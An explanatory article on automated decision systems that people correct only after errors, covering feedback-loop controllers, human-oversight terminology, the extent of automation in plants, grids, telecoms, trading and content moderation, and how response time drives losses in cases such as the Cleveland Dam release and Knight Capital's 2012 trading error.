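# Automated systems that people correct only after errors

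## What it means to correct an algorithm after the error

An automated decision system takes in data, chooses an action by a rule or a learned model, and carries it out without a person approving that action. Examples include spam filters, thermostats and oil refinery controllers. People usually keep some role in such a system, but often they step in only after an alarm, a complaint or visible damage shows that the system has made an error. This arrangement, correction after the error, is much older than AI. For example, the float valve in a toilet cistern refills it unsupervised, and the householder steps in when water runs across the floor.

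### From sensor to valve

For example, liquid might flow into a tank in a chemical plant at a steady rate and leave through a valve at the bottom. The tank is 2.5 metres deep, and the plant runs best when the liquid is 2 metres deep. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, a small computer. The controller compares the reading with the set point, which is the level an engineer has chosen for it to maintain, in this case 2 metres. It then calculates a new position for the valve, and a motor moves the valve there.

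The calculation can be very simple:

valve opening in per cent = 50 + 40 × (measured level in metres − 2)

The valve is half open when the level is exactly 2 metres. At 2.1 metres it opens to 54 per cent, more liquid leaves, and the level falls back. The sensor measures the new level and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this a feedback loop, or closed loop, because the result of each action becomes the input to the next. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, contrasts it with an open loop, where fixed settings control the output whatever the result, and with manual mode, where people do everything. (Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and motors.) A large plant has many such loops, some nested so that the result of one supplies the set point of another.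 Their cycles last from milliseconds to minutes.

The formula above is a fixed rule, so anyone who has it can work out beforehand what the valve will do at any reading. A learned model replaces the formula with behaviour that a computer has derived from data or trial runs. The Japanese company ENEOS Materials has used one for a job much like the tank's. In 2022, operators at one purification tower in its Yokkaichi plant were still repeatedly adjusting valves to keep the tower's level stable, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-equipment maker Yokogawa. Yokogawa had helped to develop a controller that learns by reinforcement, which means it tries actions and keeps those that score well. Yokogawa (2022) reported that this controller needed only a limited number of learning trials and then ran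 a distillation column for 840 hours. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant would adopt it for regular use after a field test of almost a year. These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, but they do establish that learned models already control valves in a working plant.

Fixed rules and learned models differ mainly in what an engineer can inspect when correcting an error. The engineer can read a fixed rule line by line and test it against the reading that went wrong. A learned model has no such lines to read, so the engineer may have to search the training data or the trials for the cause. AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps with software tools, are built on learned models.

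### Where a person can stand

A person can be in any of four positions relative to an automated action. The right-hand column gives the phrases that officials and engineers commonly use.

| When a person acts | In the tank example | Usual phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The controller proposes a valve position and an operator confirms it | In the loop |
| During the action | The valve moves by itself while an operator watches and can override it | On the loop |
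| After an error | The operator does other work until an alarm sounds or someone reports a spill | Usually out of the loop |
| Never | Nobody watches, and no report reaches anyone who could change the controller | Out of the loop |

Rankings of this sort go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Its scale of automation has ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing all of it. The differences between three adjacent levels in the middle matter most here. At the first, the computer acts only if a person approves. At the second, it gives a person time to stop the action, and at the third, it acts and then reports what it did.

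The loop phrases are coarser. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave widely cited definitions for weapons. A robot with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command, and one with a human on the loop acts under an operator who can override it. "Out of the loop" covers everything else, including both a system that somebody will repair tomorrow and one that nobody will ever look at. Lawyers sometimes put the boundary elsewhere. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) describes EU content moderation rules that require qualified staff to handle complaints about removals that an algorithm may have made alone. It counts those staff as in the loop, "albeit only ex post" (after the decision).

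The labels also depend on where one draws the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering and the choice to switch the device on, but on the loop if it includes only speed and distance. The tank has the same ambiguity, since an engineer chose the 2 metres. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, concludes that the Department of Defense should drop this vocabulary and ask how far people keep control of the process.

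A safer approach is to take a single action, such as one movement of a valve, and ask when a person could first have changed it. Koen Cobbaert's 2021 scheme for medical devices, printed in the handbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence*, applies a similar test. It classes a device as "no control" if the user cannot intervene in time, regardless of what the user can see. By that standard, an operator who watches a screen but always reacts too late is correcting after the error, even if their job description calls them a supervisor.

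### The steps of a correction

Suppose the tank's sensor sticks at 1.8 metres. The controller applies its formula and closes the valve to 42 per cent. More liquid now enters than leaves, so the level rises while the reading stays at 1.8. The tank overflows even though the controller and the valve have worked as designed.

After a controller lets a tank overflow, somebody has to notice the spill and then find its cause. The puddle on the floor is little help in finding the cause, because a surge in the inflow, a jammed valve or a mistyped set point would have left the same one. An operator then has to stop the error, for instance by switching the controller to manual mode and opening the valve by hand. Finally, people have to undo the damage by pumping up the liquid, cleaning the floor and making up for the lost product.

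Response time is the time from the first wrong action until people have noticed it, found its cause and stopped it. If people take 40 minutes to notice the error, 15 to trace the fault and 5 to stop it by opening a valve, the response time is an hour. Opening the valve faster could save at most five minutes. Response time doesn't include undoing the effects of the error, which may take far longer or be impossible.

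The steps of a correction can come in different orders. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, proposes that operators have "stop-the-line" authority, the right to halt a whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. Stopping first limits the damage but also halts sound decisions. Somebody still has to find the cause afterwards, or the fault will return when the system restarts, so the checklist calls for a root-cause analysis after failures. It also calls for decision logs. In an office system, staff need these logs to undo the errors, because they must find every earlier decision that the same fault affected.

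Noticing is the step on which the others wait, and errors come to light in three ways.

An alarm is the quickest way for people to learn of an error. If a tank's level sensor sticks, a separate float switch near the rim would still set off an alarm. But an alarm that relied on the stuck sensor would stay silent, and any alarm covers only the conditions that its designer foresaw and chose to measure.

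Anyone who suffers from an error or notices it can complain, even if no engineer foresaw that kind of error. But they must realise that something went wrong and know whom to tell. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) points out that people may not even know that an automated system has made a decision about them. Complaints are also more likely to reveal wrongful refusals than wrongful acceptances, because an applicant who was wrongly accepted has no reason to complain.

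An audit can find both errors because the auditor picks the cases. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling decision logs at a set rate, such as 10 per cent, and including favourable as well as unfavourable outcomes. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a month and gets 100 of them wrong, a random tenth will contain about ten errors among 10,000 cases that staff must read. The audit will lead staff to the other 90 only if those ten reveal a shared cause. A monthly sample can also leave an error undetected for weeks.

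### Why anyone would wait for the error

Correcting errors afterwards is sensible for many processes, and for some it is the only feasible option, even though these gaps can make it look negligent.

People correct some automated systems only after errors partly because the systems act too fast. No operator can approve each movement of a valve that adjusts every few milliseconds. The volume of decisions is a larger reason. If an online platform's filter makes a million decisions a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, checking them all beforehand would take about 8,300 hours of work, or more than a thousand eight-hour shifts, every day. If users contest one decision in a thousand, reviewers can spend ten minutes on each appeal, twenty times as long, and need only about 21 shifts a day.

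Requiring human control before a system acts can also do harm. The handbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of robotic eye surgery, where real-time human control may be more dangerous because the surgeon has a limited view of the situation. It recommends continuous oversight and periodic review of results, for single patients or whole groups. Prior approval also often involves less human judgment than it appears to. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. An organisation that admits this and sets up a good appeals desk may serve people better than one that pays staff to approve outputs without properly reviewing them.

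The EDPS nevertheless regards oversight during operation as the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. The EDPS accepts lighter oversight in its checklist where the risk is low. It also considers a system badly designed if it needs frequent human intervention at any stage to avoid harm, and says such a system should not be used until it is fixed. Correcting errors afterwards suits a process whose errors are rare, small, visible and reversible.

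A spam filter that misfiles a wanted email comes close to meeting those conditions, because the recipient can find the message in the spam folder and restore it with one click. But if the message was a job offer that expired on Friday, restoring it on Monday does not bring back the offer.

A floodgate meets almost none of them. Cleveland Dam, above North Vancouver in Canada, has a spillway gate that for years rose and fell automatically to keep the reservoir or the river below it steady. It worked like the tank and its valve, on a larger scale. On 1 October 2020 the gate unexpectedly began to lower. According to the case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, a gauge just below the dam recorded the river's flow jumping from 50 to 325 cubic metres per second and its level rising from 1.8 to 4 metres. A witness on a platform above the river separately estimated that the water rose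 about three metres within three minutes. The dam had no alarm to warn the public. The water swept at least five people downstream and killed two of them, a father and his son. Metro Vancouver, the regional authority that runs the dam, named human error in programming the gate's control system as the clearest contributing factor.

Metro Vancouver had corrected this gate before. After it lowered unexpectedly in 2001 and trapped four fishermen, the authority replaced the mechanical controls with an electronic automated system. After another unexpected release in June 2002, it added a river gauge, duplicate measuring systems and internal alarms, but decided against a public warning system because of technical difficulties. It installed public alarms and an emergency override for the gate only after the deaths in 2020. Learning from each error was reasonable, but the next error could still send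 water down the river before anyone could act. An operator can raise a gate again about as surely as a reader can move an email back to the inbox, but whether that is enough depends on whether the consequences can also be reversed and how quickly they arrive.

Anyone judging whether a process can safely run this way should therefore ask how much of it already runs without a person deciding, and how fast damage builds up before anyone stops it. They should also ask where errors and attackers can get in, and whether automatic recovery could spread a failure. They need to know which errors only the person harmed can see, whether the people called in can still take over, and which limits and stops take effect before those people step in. Finally, they should ask how adding AI would change each answer.

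## How much already runs without a person deciding

Automatic systems have made nearly all the fast, routine decisions in power grids, telephone networks and internet routing for decades. Hardly anyone counts these decisions, because nobody proposes to hand them back to people. The published percentages come mostly from newer or more disputed uses, such as removing online posts or letting software repair a mobile network. The sources also measure different things: robots, trades, removed posts, or employees' opinions of their own company.

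### Plants, robots and power grids

In a refinery or chemical plant, controllers like the one on the tank adjust valves, pumps and heaters, often once a second or faster, while operators respond to alarms. Most controllers follow a fixed rule, usually the tank's formula extended to account for how long the level has been off target and how fast it is changing. The learned controller at the ENEOS Materials plant still seems to be an exception.

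A plant can be less automated than its drawings show, because operators can switch a control loop to manual. Some loops stay that way for months because a valve sticks or somebody tuned the controller badly. No public body seems to count these loops, and how much they lower the automated percentage depends on whether it measures loops or adjustments. Suppose operators have left 30 of a plant's 100 loops in manual, so 70 per cent of the loops are automated. If each automatic loop adjusts its valve once a second, the 70 loops make 252,000 adjustments an hour. Operators who move each manual valve twice an hour make 60, so 99.98 per cent of the adjustments are automated. Neither percentage shows whether operators control the most dangerous valve by hand.

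Wiese, in *How autonomous are today's industrial systems*, an article from the equipment maker ABB, distinguishes "automated" systems from "autonomous" ones, which can act independently of direct human control. He borrows the levels that US regulators use for self-driving cars and considers Level 3 a fair target for industry. At that level the operator must be ready to take back control whenever the system signals. A plant could therefore run thousands of unattended loops and still not be autonomous by its supplier's definition.

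Factory robots are easier to count. Factories had a record 5 million in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. But a robot that repeats one programmed weld all day counts the same as one that uses a camera and a learned model to choose where to grip each part. The total also doesn't show what share of factory work robots do. A worker can stop a robot with an emergency button, and a switch on the safety fence usually stops it when someone opens the gate.

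Power grids contain some of the fastest automatic decisions. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault, such as a short circuit. On a high-voltage line this typically takes about a tenth of a second or less, which is too fast for a person to intervene. People decide afterwards whether to switch the line back on, though on many lines the equipment first tries once automatically.

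Automatic generation control is slower. Every few seconds, a computer compares the grid's frequency with its target and signals selected power stations to produce slightly more or less. Operators can monitor and suspend it. Both systems rely mainly on fixed rules, with settings that engineers calculate in advance. Machine learning is more established in forecasting demand and the output of wind and solar farms, so a grid can use a good deal of AI without AI operating any breakers.

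### Telephone networks, routing and the cloud

Telephone exchanges have connected calls without a human operator for generations, and mobile networks pass a moving phone from one mast to the next in a fraction of a second. Internet routers choose paths for data automatically, using fixed preferences set by engineers and information that neighbouring networks exchange about which addresses they can reach. Routers forward packets within microseconds, though a route change can take seconds or minutes to spread. In cloud data centres, software sends requests to healthy servers and starts extra ones when demand rises, mostly by fixed thresholds, though some operators add learned forecasts. Engineers write the rules beforehand and usually step in when an alarm or a customer reports trouble. No one publishes the share of these decisions made without a person, but it is presumably close to 100 per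 cent.

The telecoms industry measures how far networks manage themselves, using software that finds faults, traces their causes and repairs them. TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, rates this on a scale from 0, where people run the network by hand with some monitoring aids, to 5, where the network runs itself. TM Forum's *Where are operators on the path to truly autonomous networks* describes Level 4 as the shift from automation that people define to "true autonomous decision-making".

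Level 4 networks are only partly autonomous. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) lists the five things TM Forum scores: awareness of what is happening, analysis of why, the decision, its execution, and the intent, meaning the goal. At Level 4 the system handles the first four, but people still share in setting the goal. The system sets its own goals only at Level 5. Level 4 also applies only to "select scenarios", each one kind of task in one part of a network.

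In June 2026, the operator NBN Co received Australia's first Level 4 validation from TM Forum. It covers one scenario, in which certain weather causes the atmosphere to bend radio signals, degrading wireless broadband. NBN Co's system, built with the equipment maker Ericsson, uses an AI agent to predict the problem, find its cause and carry out a fix, which it can also reverse. Ericsson said this happens without human intervention "in the standard operational flow", which leaves open how often events depart from that flow and who is on duty when they do. By June, TM Forum had awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators, an average of fewer than three each.

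Estimates for whole companies are much lower and disagree with one another. In TM Forum's survey for its March 2026 report, 21 per cent of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19 per cent a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. The survey covered 125 people at 80 companies, so some companies counted more than once. If the earlier survey was the same size, the rise is two or three people. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, whereas an Accenture study cited in the same article put 79 per cent of them at Level 0 or 1. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* puts the share of operators running "highly autonomous networks" at 6 per cent.

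These figures can't all measure the same thing. IBM's 6 per cent may be compatible with TM Forum's 21 per cent, since "highly autonomous" is TM Forum's name for Level 4 and the 21 per cent includes Level 3. Accenture's finding is harder to reconcile with a typical operator at Level 2 or above. The scoring probably explains part of the gap. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* describes TM Forum's evaluation tool as a self-assessment, and Fierce Network reported that TM Forum found the tool too subjective.

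TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* reports that some operators estimate they could resolve 95 per cent of fault reports without people if they had enough automation. Because this is an estimate of what is possible, it is even weaker evidence of how much already runs without people. In the same article, China Mobile cites a cut of more than 30 per cent in back-office staffing for operations and maintenance after reaching Level 4 in its network operations centres. That is a large saving, but it suggests that people still do much of the work. Almost a third of respondents had introduced generative AI into network operations, but they might include those who only use a chatbot to draft reports for engineers, as well as those who use software that changes settings.

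### Trading and advertising

On a stock exchange, a trading algorithm decides what to buy or sell, when, and at what price, sometimes within microseconds. In India, algorithms accounted for 57 per cent of trades in the cash market for shares and 70 per cent in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset), according to the broker Angel One's *Algo Trading Now Makes Up 57% of Equity Cash* (2025). *Trading with machine* (2025), a Business Standard editorial based on data from India's National Stock Exchange, also found that machines dominate every segment.

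Algorithms' share of trading depends on how trades are counted, because every trade has two sides. Suppose algorithms account for 57 per cent of all buying and selling, and the exchange pairs buyers and sellers at random. People would be on both sides of 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18 per cent, of trades. Algorithms would be on both sides of about 32 per cent, and on at least one side of about 82 per cent. Real pairing isn't random, but the example shows how 32, 57 and 82 per cent could all be accurate figures for the same market.

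Trades labeled "algorithmic" also differ widely in how much the software decides. A fund manager may decide to buy a million shares and use software only to split the order into small pieces. Another firm's program may choose the shares as well. Sources disagree about the reason for the growth. Angel One credits small investors, but a brokerage executive quoted in Moneycontrol's *Co location based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* said most of the volume comes from institutions and firms trading their own money. He said retail use had grown from almost nothing.

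Europe's markets regulator, ESMA, had the same difficulty when it studied high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of algorithmic trading. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA* (2014), such trading made up between 24 and 43 per cent of the value traded in a sample of 100 shares, depending on the method. The lower figure covered firms whose main business was high-frequency trading. The higher one identified it by how briefly orders lasted, so it also included the trading desks of large banks. The data are from May 2013, so they don't show how much high-frequency trading there is now, but they do show how much the estimate depends on the definition.

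Surveys of AI in finance can seem to contradict this. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026) covers the fourth survey of firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reported that 80 per cent of the firms had deployed AI agents but only 2 per cent gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater were among the firms that did not let AI decide on trades by itself. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, also described the use of AI in autonomous trading as limited.

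The survey and the trading data are compatible, because a firm can forbid an AI agent to trade while older algorithms place most of its orders. The 2 per cent figure therefore reflects trust in one new technology and is a poor measure of how much trading is automatic. It is also based on self-reports from about 100 firms. They bought 53 per cent of their most important AI systems from other companies, and only 24 per cent of firms said they understood such systems in depth, so some may not know exactly how much their software decides.

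While a web page loads, an automatic auction sells its ad space, often in about a tenth of a second. Machine-learning models commonly estimate how likely the viewer is to click, and bidding software uses that estimate to set a price. The advertiser sets a budget and a target beforehand and reads the results later. The industry usually measures automation by the share of spending that goes to "programmatic" advertising, which doesn't show how many sales happen without a person deciding. The category includes deals that salespeople negotiate and software only delivers, and a single expensive campaign can outweigh millions of cheap automatic sales.

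### Spam and content moderation

Large email services run practically every incoming message through a spam filter, which checks it within seconds. The filter typically combines fixed rules, such as lists of blocked senders, with a model trained on earlier spam. Recipients can recover a misclassified message only if it reaches the spam folder, and many mail systems reject the most suspicious messages outright.

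Content moderation has the most detailed public record of any sector here. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send a statement of reasons to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* when they restrict a user's content, for instance by removing or hiding a post. The database's running counter has shown about 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over 180 days, or about 245 a second. Platforms marked 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated. People often review a decision only after a user objects. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

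The 43 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks because the database covers only restrictions and leaves out every post that a filter scanned and allowed. If a filter checks a thousand posts and removes one, which a moderator then confirms, the database will include one decision that is not fully automated and omit the other 999. The figure also isn't mainly about social media. Unsafe or prohibited products and faulty consumer information are among the three violations that platforms report most, which suggests that many of the statements concern listings in online shops.

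Platforms also fill in the forms differently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared all 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports for the same months. TikTok marked 91 per cent of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none, although it supposedly made practically all of them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers considered implausible without automation. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, yet their reports described extensive automated moderation. Pinterest labelled 99 per cent of its decisions partially automated, while its report gave very high levels of full automation.

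Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest account for at least 405 million of the 630 million statements. If they had labelled all of those decisions fully automated, the share for the eight platforms would have been about 64 percentage points higher, even if no platform moderated any differently. We therefore can't work out the true share from the labels alone.

Even the number of decisions is uncertain. Excluding advertisements, YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database held only 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues found this mismatch by checking the first reports in a new common format against the database. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*, the format lets anyone easily make this check and compare volumes across platforms.

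### The sectors side by side

The speeds in the table are typical orders of magnitude, and individual systems differ.

| Process | What the system decides, and how fast | Best available measure of extent | Fixed rules or learned models | When a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants | Valve, pump and heater settings; milliseconds to minutes | No public count; some loops are in manual | Mostly fixed rules | At any time in principle, often after an alarm |
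| Grid protection | Whether to disconnect a faulty line; about 0.1 seconds or less | No public count; practically all such faults | Fixed rules | After the line has disconnected |
| Generation control | Small changes in power station output; every few seconds | No public count | Mostly fixed rules; learned forecasts | During operation |
| Factory robots | Movements and grips; milliseconds to seconds | 5 million robots in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics) | Mostly programmed paths; some learned vision | During operation, by stopping the robot |
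| Telephone and mobile networks | Connections in a fraction of a second; repairs in seconds to hours | 21% of respondents at Level 3 or above (Fierce Network) | Fixed rules for connections; some AI in repairs | In repairs, mainly when a case falls outside the standard flow |
| Internet routing and cloud | Paths for data, choice of servers; microseconds to minutes | No public count | Mostly fixed rules | Usually after an alarm or complaint |
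| Securities trading | What to trade, when and at what price; microseconds upwards | India, 2025: 57% of cash trades, 70% of derivatives (Angel One) | Both | Before, through limits; otherwise after the trade |
| Online advertising | Which advertisement to show and its price; about 0.1 seconds | Trade figures cover spending only | Mostly learned models | After the results come in |
| Spam filtering | Whether to deliver, file or refuse a message; seconds | No public count; practically all messages at large services | Both | After filing, if the message reaches a folder |
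| Content moderation | Whether to restrict a post or listing; under a second to days | 43% of recorded restrictions (European Commission) | Both | Before some decisions; after others, on complaint |

The time available for a decision distinguishes these sectors better than the percentages do. When a decision must be made within about a second, people have no time to approve it, and automation is nearly complete, even where no one has measured it. People can take part only when minutes or hours are available, as in repairing a network or judging a disputed post. Learned models and AI agents are now taking over this slower work from people. The oldest and fastest systems, such as relays and routers, still run mainly on fixed rules.

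### The people behind the percentages

A system can seem more automatic than it is because people work out of sight. Spam filters learn partly from users who press "report spam", and moderation models learn from examples that paid workers have labelled. In network operations, people handle the cases that software can't. The research firm TeckNexus tracks 50 operators and found none that had removed human review of these cases, according to Telecoms Tech News. A count of automated decisions may leave these people out, but the service would get worse without them.

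Official figures can also understate automation, because they may not separate real human decisions from the unthinking approvals that the EDPS counts as automated. A process labelled "partially automated" could involve an hour of careful review or a two-second click. Suppose software handles 10,000 cases and sends 4,000 of them to staff for approval. On paper the process is 60 per cent automated, but if staff approve 3,900 of those 4,000 cases without really looking, it is 99 per cent automated by the EDPS's standard.

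None of the public sources measures how many automated actions a person could have changed before they took effect, or how often anyone did. An organisation can measure this for its own process if its logs record when the system acted, when a person first saw the case and whether that person changed anything. If staff have not overruled the system in a year, the system may be excellent or the staff may have stopped checking. Adding a few cases with known errors would help to show which.

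## How fast damage builds up before anyone stops it

If a faulty process does harm at a steady rate, a short calculation gives the loss:

loss = harm per minute × response time in minutes + cost of undoing the damage

*KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a storage program crash at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that disrupted a recommendation service three layers above it. The company estimated that this cost $5,200 in sales every minute. Engineers had typically needed about 30 minutes to diagnose a failure like this, enough to lose $156,000 in sales. With a new AI diagnosis tool they needed about five, reducing the lost sales to $26,000. These are sales, not profits, and some shoppers presumably came back later, so the real loss was smaller. But the estimate leaves out any minutes before the alert and after the diagnosis.

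### Where the minutes go

Engineers who run cloud services divide response time into four steps, rather than the three of noticing, finding the cause and stopping. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) lists detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. Triage means judging how serious the problem is and choosing a team to handle it, so it belongs with finding the cause.

Many companies track a "time to mitigate", but they don't all measure it from the same point. *FixItFlow* (2026), a study of Microsoft's systems, counts from detection, whereas *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) counts from the onset of the fault. If a fault runs unnoticed for 40 minutes and staff then fix it in 20, the first definition gives 20 minutes and the second gives 60. Losses have to be calculated over the full 60 minutes, because the fault does harm even before anyone notices it.

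Stopping the fault is often quick. Whether it takes longer to notice the fault or to find its cause depends mostly on whether an alarm covers it. If one does, finding the cause tends to take longer. At Kuaishou, this took 52 minutes on average before the company introduced its tool and 11.8 minutes afterwards. If no alarm covers the fault, noticing it can take far longer than everything else. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in its other cloud services. Engineers also took longer to resolve the incidents that people reported, partly because an automatic alert often names the failing service and links to instructions.

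Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Diviner* that the median time to mitigate incidents at Meta varied more than tenfold depending on the cause. Engineers could end some incidents by reversing a change, but for others they had to repair data or retrain a model.

Even a working alarm can be slow. Chen and colleagues describe one monitor that raises an alert when more than 4 per cent of requests have failed over the past 60 minutes. With steady traffic and no earlier failures, the alert comes after 2.4 minutes if every request starts to fail, after 48 minutes if 5 per cent fail, and never if 3 per cent fail. Averaging across a whole service can also hide failures. Jiang and colleagues describe a service that handles 680,000 requests a second through one interface and 1,600 through another. When 90 per cent of requests through the second interface fail, more than 99 per cent of the service's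 requests still succeed.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2012 Knight Capital, a US brokerage that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost about $460 million through a software error that lasted 45 minutes. Most of the public detail comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

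Knight's router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, sent child orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop once an order was filled. This was a latent defect, a fault that does no harm until particular conditions trigger it.

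Those conditions arose when the New York Stock Exchange announced a new programme for small investors' orders, to begin on 1 August 2012. Knight's programmers wrote new code for it and reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A flag is a yes-or-no marker that determines how the router treats an order. They meant to delete the old code so that "yes" could only mean the new programme. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, where "yes" still meant Power Peg, and Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check the work.

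From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". These were the first signs of the fault, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had about 89 minutes to fix the fault before the market opened at 9:30 and the runaway trading began.

Knight's emails named the faulty function, but their importance looks more obvious now than it would have that morning. *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (2026) examined the alerts that came hours before five computer outages. The raw alerts supported a partial diagnosis in one case and failed in the other four, twice because coincidental events suggested a convincing but false explanation. Software that arranged the alerts by which came first gave a full diagnosis in two cases and a partial one in three.

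When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders without stopping. Other servers later did the same, and together they turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it would have to buy back later.

Knight's senior staff noticed almost at once that large positions were building up in one account at the opening. But that account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, and the monitoring screen lagged under the volume. They looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. The SEC doesn't say how long each step took, but finding the cause seems to have taken most of the 45 minutes.

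Knight's engineers made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Going back to the previous version is a reasonable first response to trouble after an update, and Chen and colleagues found that engineers resolved 15.2 per cent of the serious generative AI incidents that way. But at Knight the previous version contained the fault, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so those seven servers began to run Power Peg too. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedures for when its staff should do that.

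### What five minutes would have cost

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

The steady rate is an average, and it probably overstates the losses in the first five minutes, partly because the failed repair spread the fault from one server to eight. The SEC order doesn't give the time of the repair. If it came after 25 minutes and made the losses eight times as fast, the rate would have been about $2.5 million a minute before the repair and $20 million a minute after it, and the first five minutes would have cost about $12 million.

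Knight also moved prices against itself. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, found that the stocks it bought heavily rose by about 4 per cent during the error, and those it sold heavily fell by about as much. According to Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, the losses appear to have arisen when Knight sold the overpriced shares back. If the extra cost of each share rose in proportion to the number Knight had already bought, the loss would grow with the square of the time. The first five of the 45 minutes would then have cost one eighty-first of the total, or less than $6 million. Stopping after five minutes would therefore have saved between $409 million and $454 million.

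To undo the damage, Knight had to sell what it had bought, which largely meant taking the loss. Daily Maverick reported that the exchange would cancel trades in only six stocks, and only those at least 30 per cent away from the opening price. Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, but WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* later gave the total as $461.1 million.

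That total leaves out other costs. Knight's shares fell 32 per cent that day and 63 per cent the next, to about a quarter of their earlier price. The firm survived by raising $400 million from investors in exchange for stock convertible into about 267 million shares, according to Knight Capital. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty. Outsiders paid too. Bogousslavsky and colleagues found that large investors' trading costs in the affected stocks stayed higher for more than a week.

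Knight's history would have been a poor guide to the size of the loss, which was about sixty times what its previous error had cost. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It then tightened the controls on that system but didn't ask more broadly whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### When harm spreads, strikes at once or can't be undone

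Some faults do more harm each minute because they reach more of the system. Jiang and colleagues report that a failure in one of Kuaishou's shared services can quickly widen from dozens of affected services to thousands. If the harm per minute keeps doubling, the loss before any cost of undoing it is:

loss = starting rate × (doubling time ÷ 0.693) × (2^(response time ÷ doubling time) − 1)

The table compares two invented faults that both start out costing $1,000 a minute. One stays at that rate, and the other's rate doubles every five minutes.

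| Stopped after | Steady harm | Harm that doubles every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $10,000 | $22,000 |
| 20 minutes | $20,000 | $108,000 |
| 30 minutes | $30,000 | $454,000 |

Stopping the steady fault after 25 minutes instead of 30 saves $5,000, a sixth of the loss. Stopping the doubling fault five minutes earlier saves about $231,000, or half. Real faults stop doubling once they have affected everything they can reach, so the formula overstates the losses from long delays. It still shows how early figures can mislead. After ten minutes the two losses differ by only $12,000, and someone who assumes a steady rate may decide that the problem can wait.

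Harm can also happen in a single step. Suppose a payroll program pays 10,000 employees $3,000 each and then, through an error, sends the whole batch again. The second $30 million leaves the account at once, and a quick response only improves the chance of getting it back before people spend it. The most useful measure of risk for a process like this is the largest amount of harm one action can do. The average loss per action can be misleading. If one batch in 10,000 goes out twice, the average is only $3,000 per batch, but the employer has to be able to survive losing $30 million in a single error.

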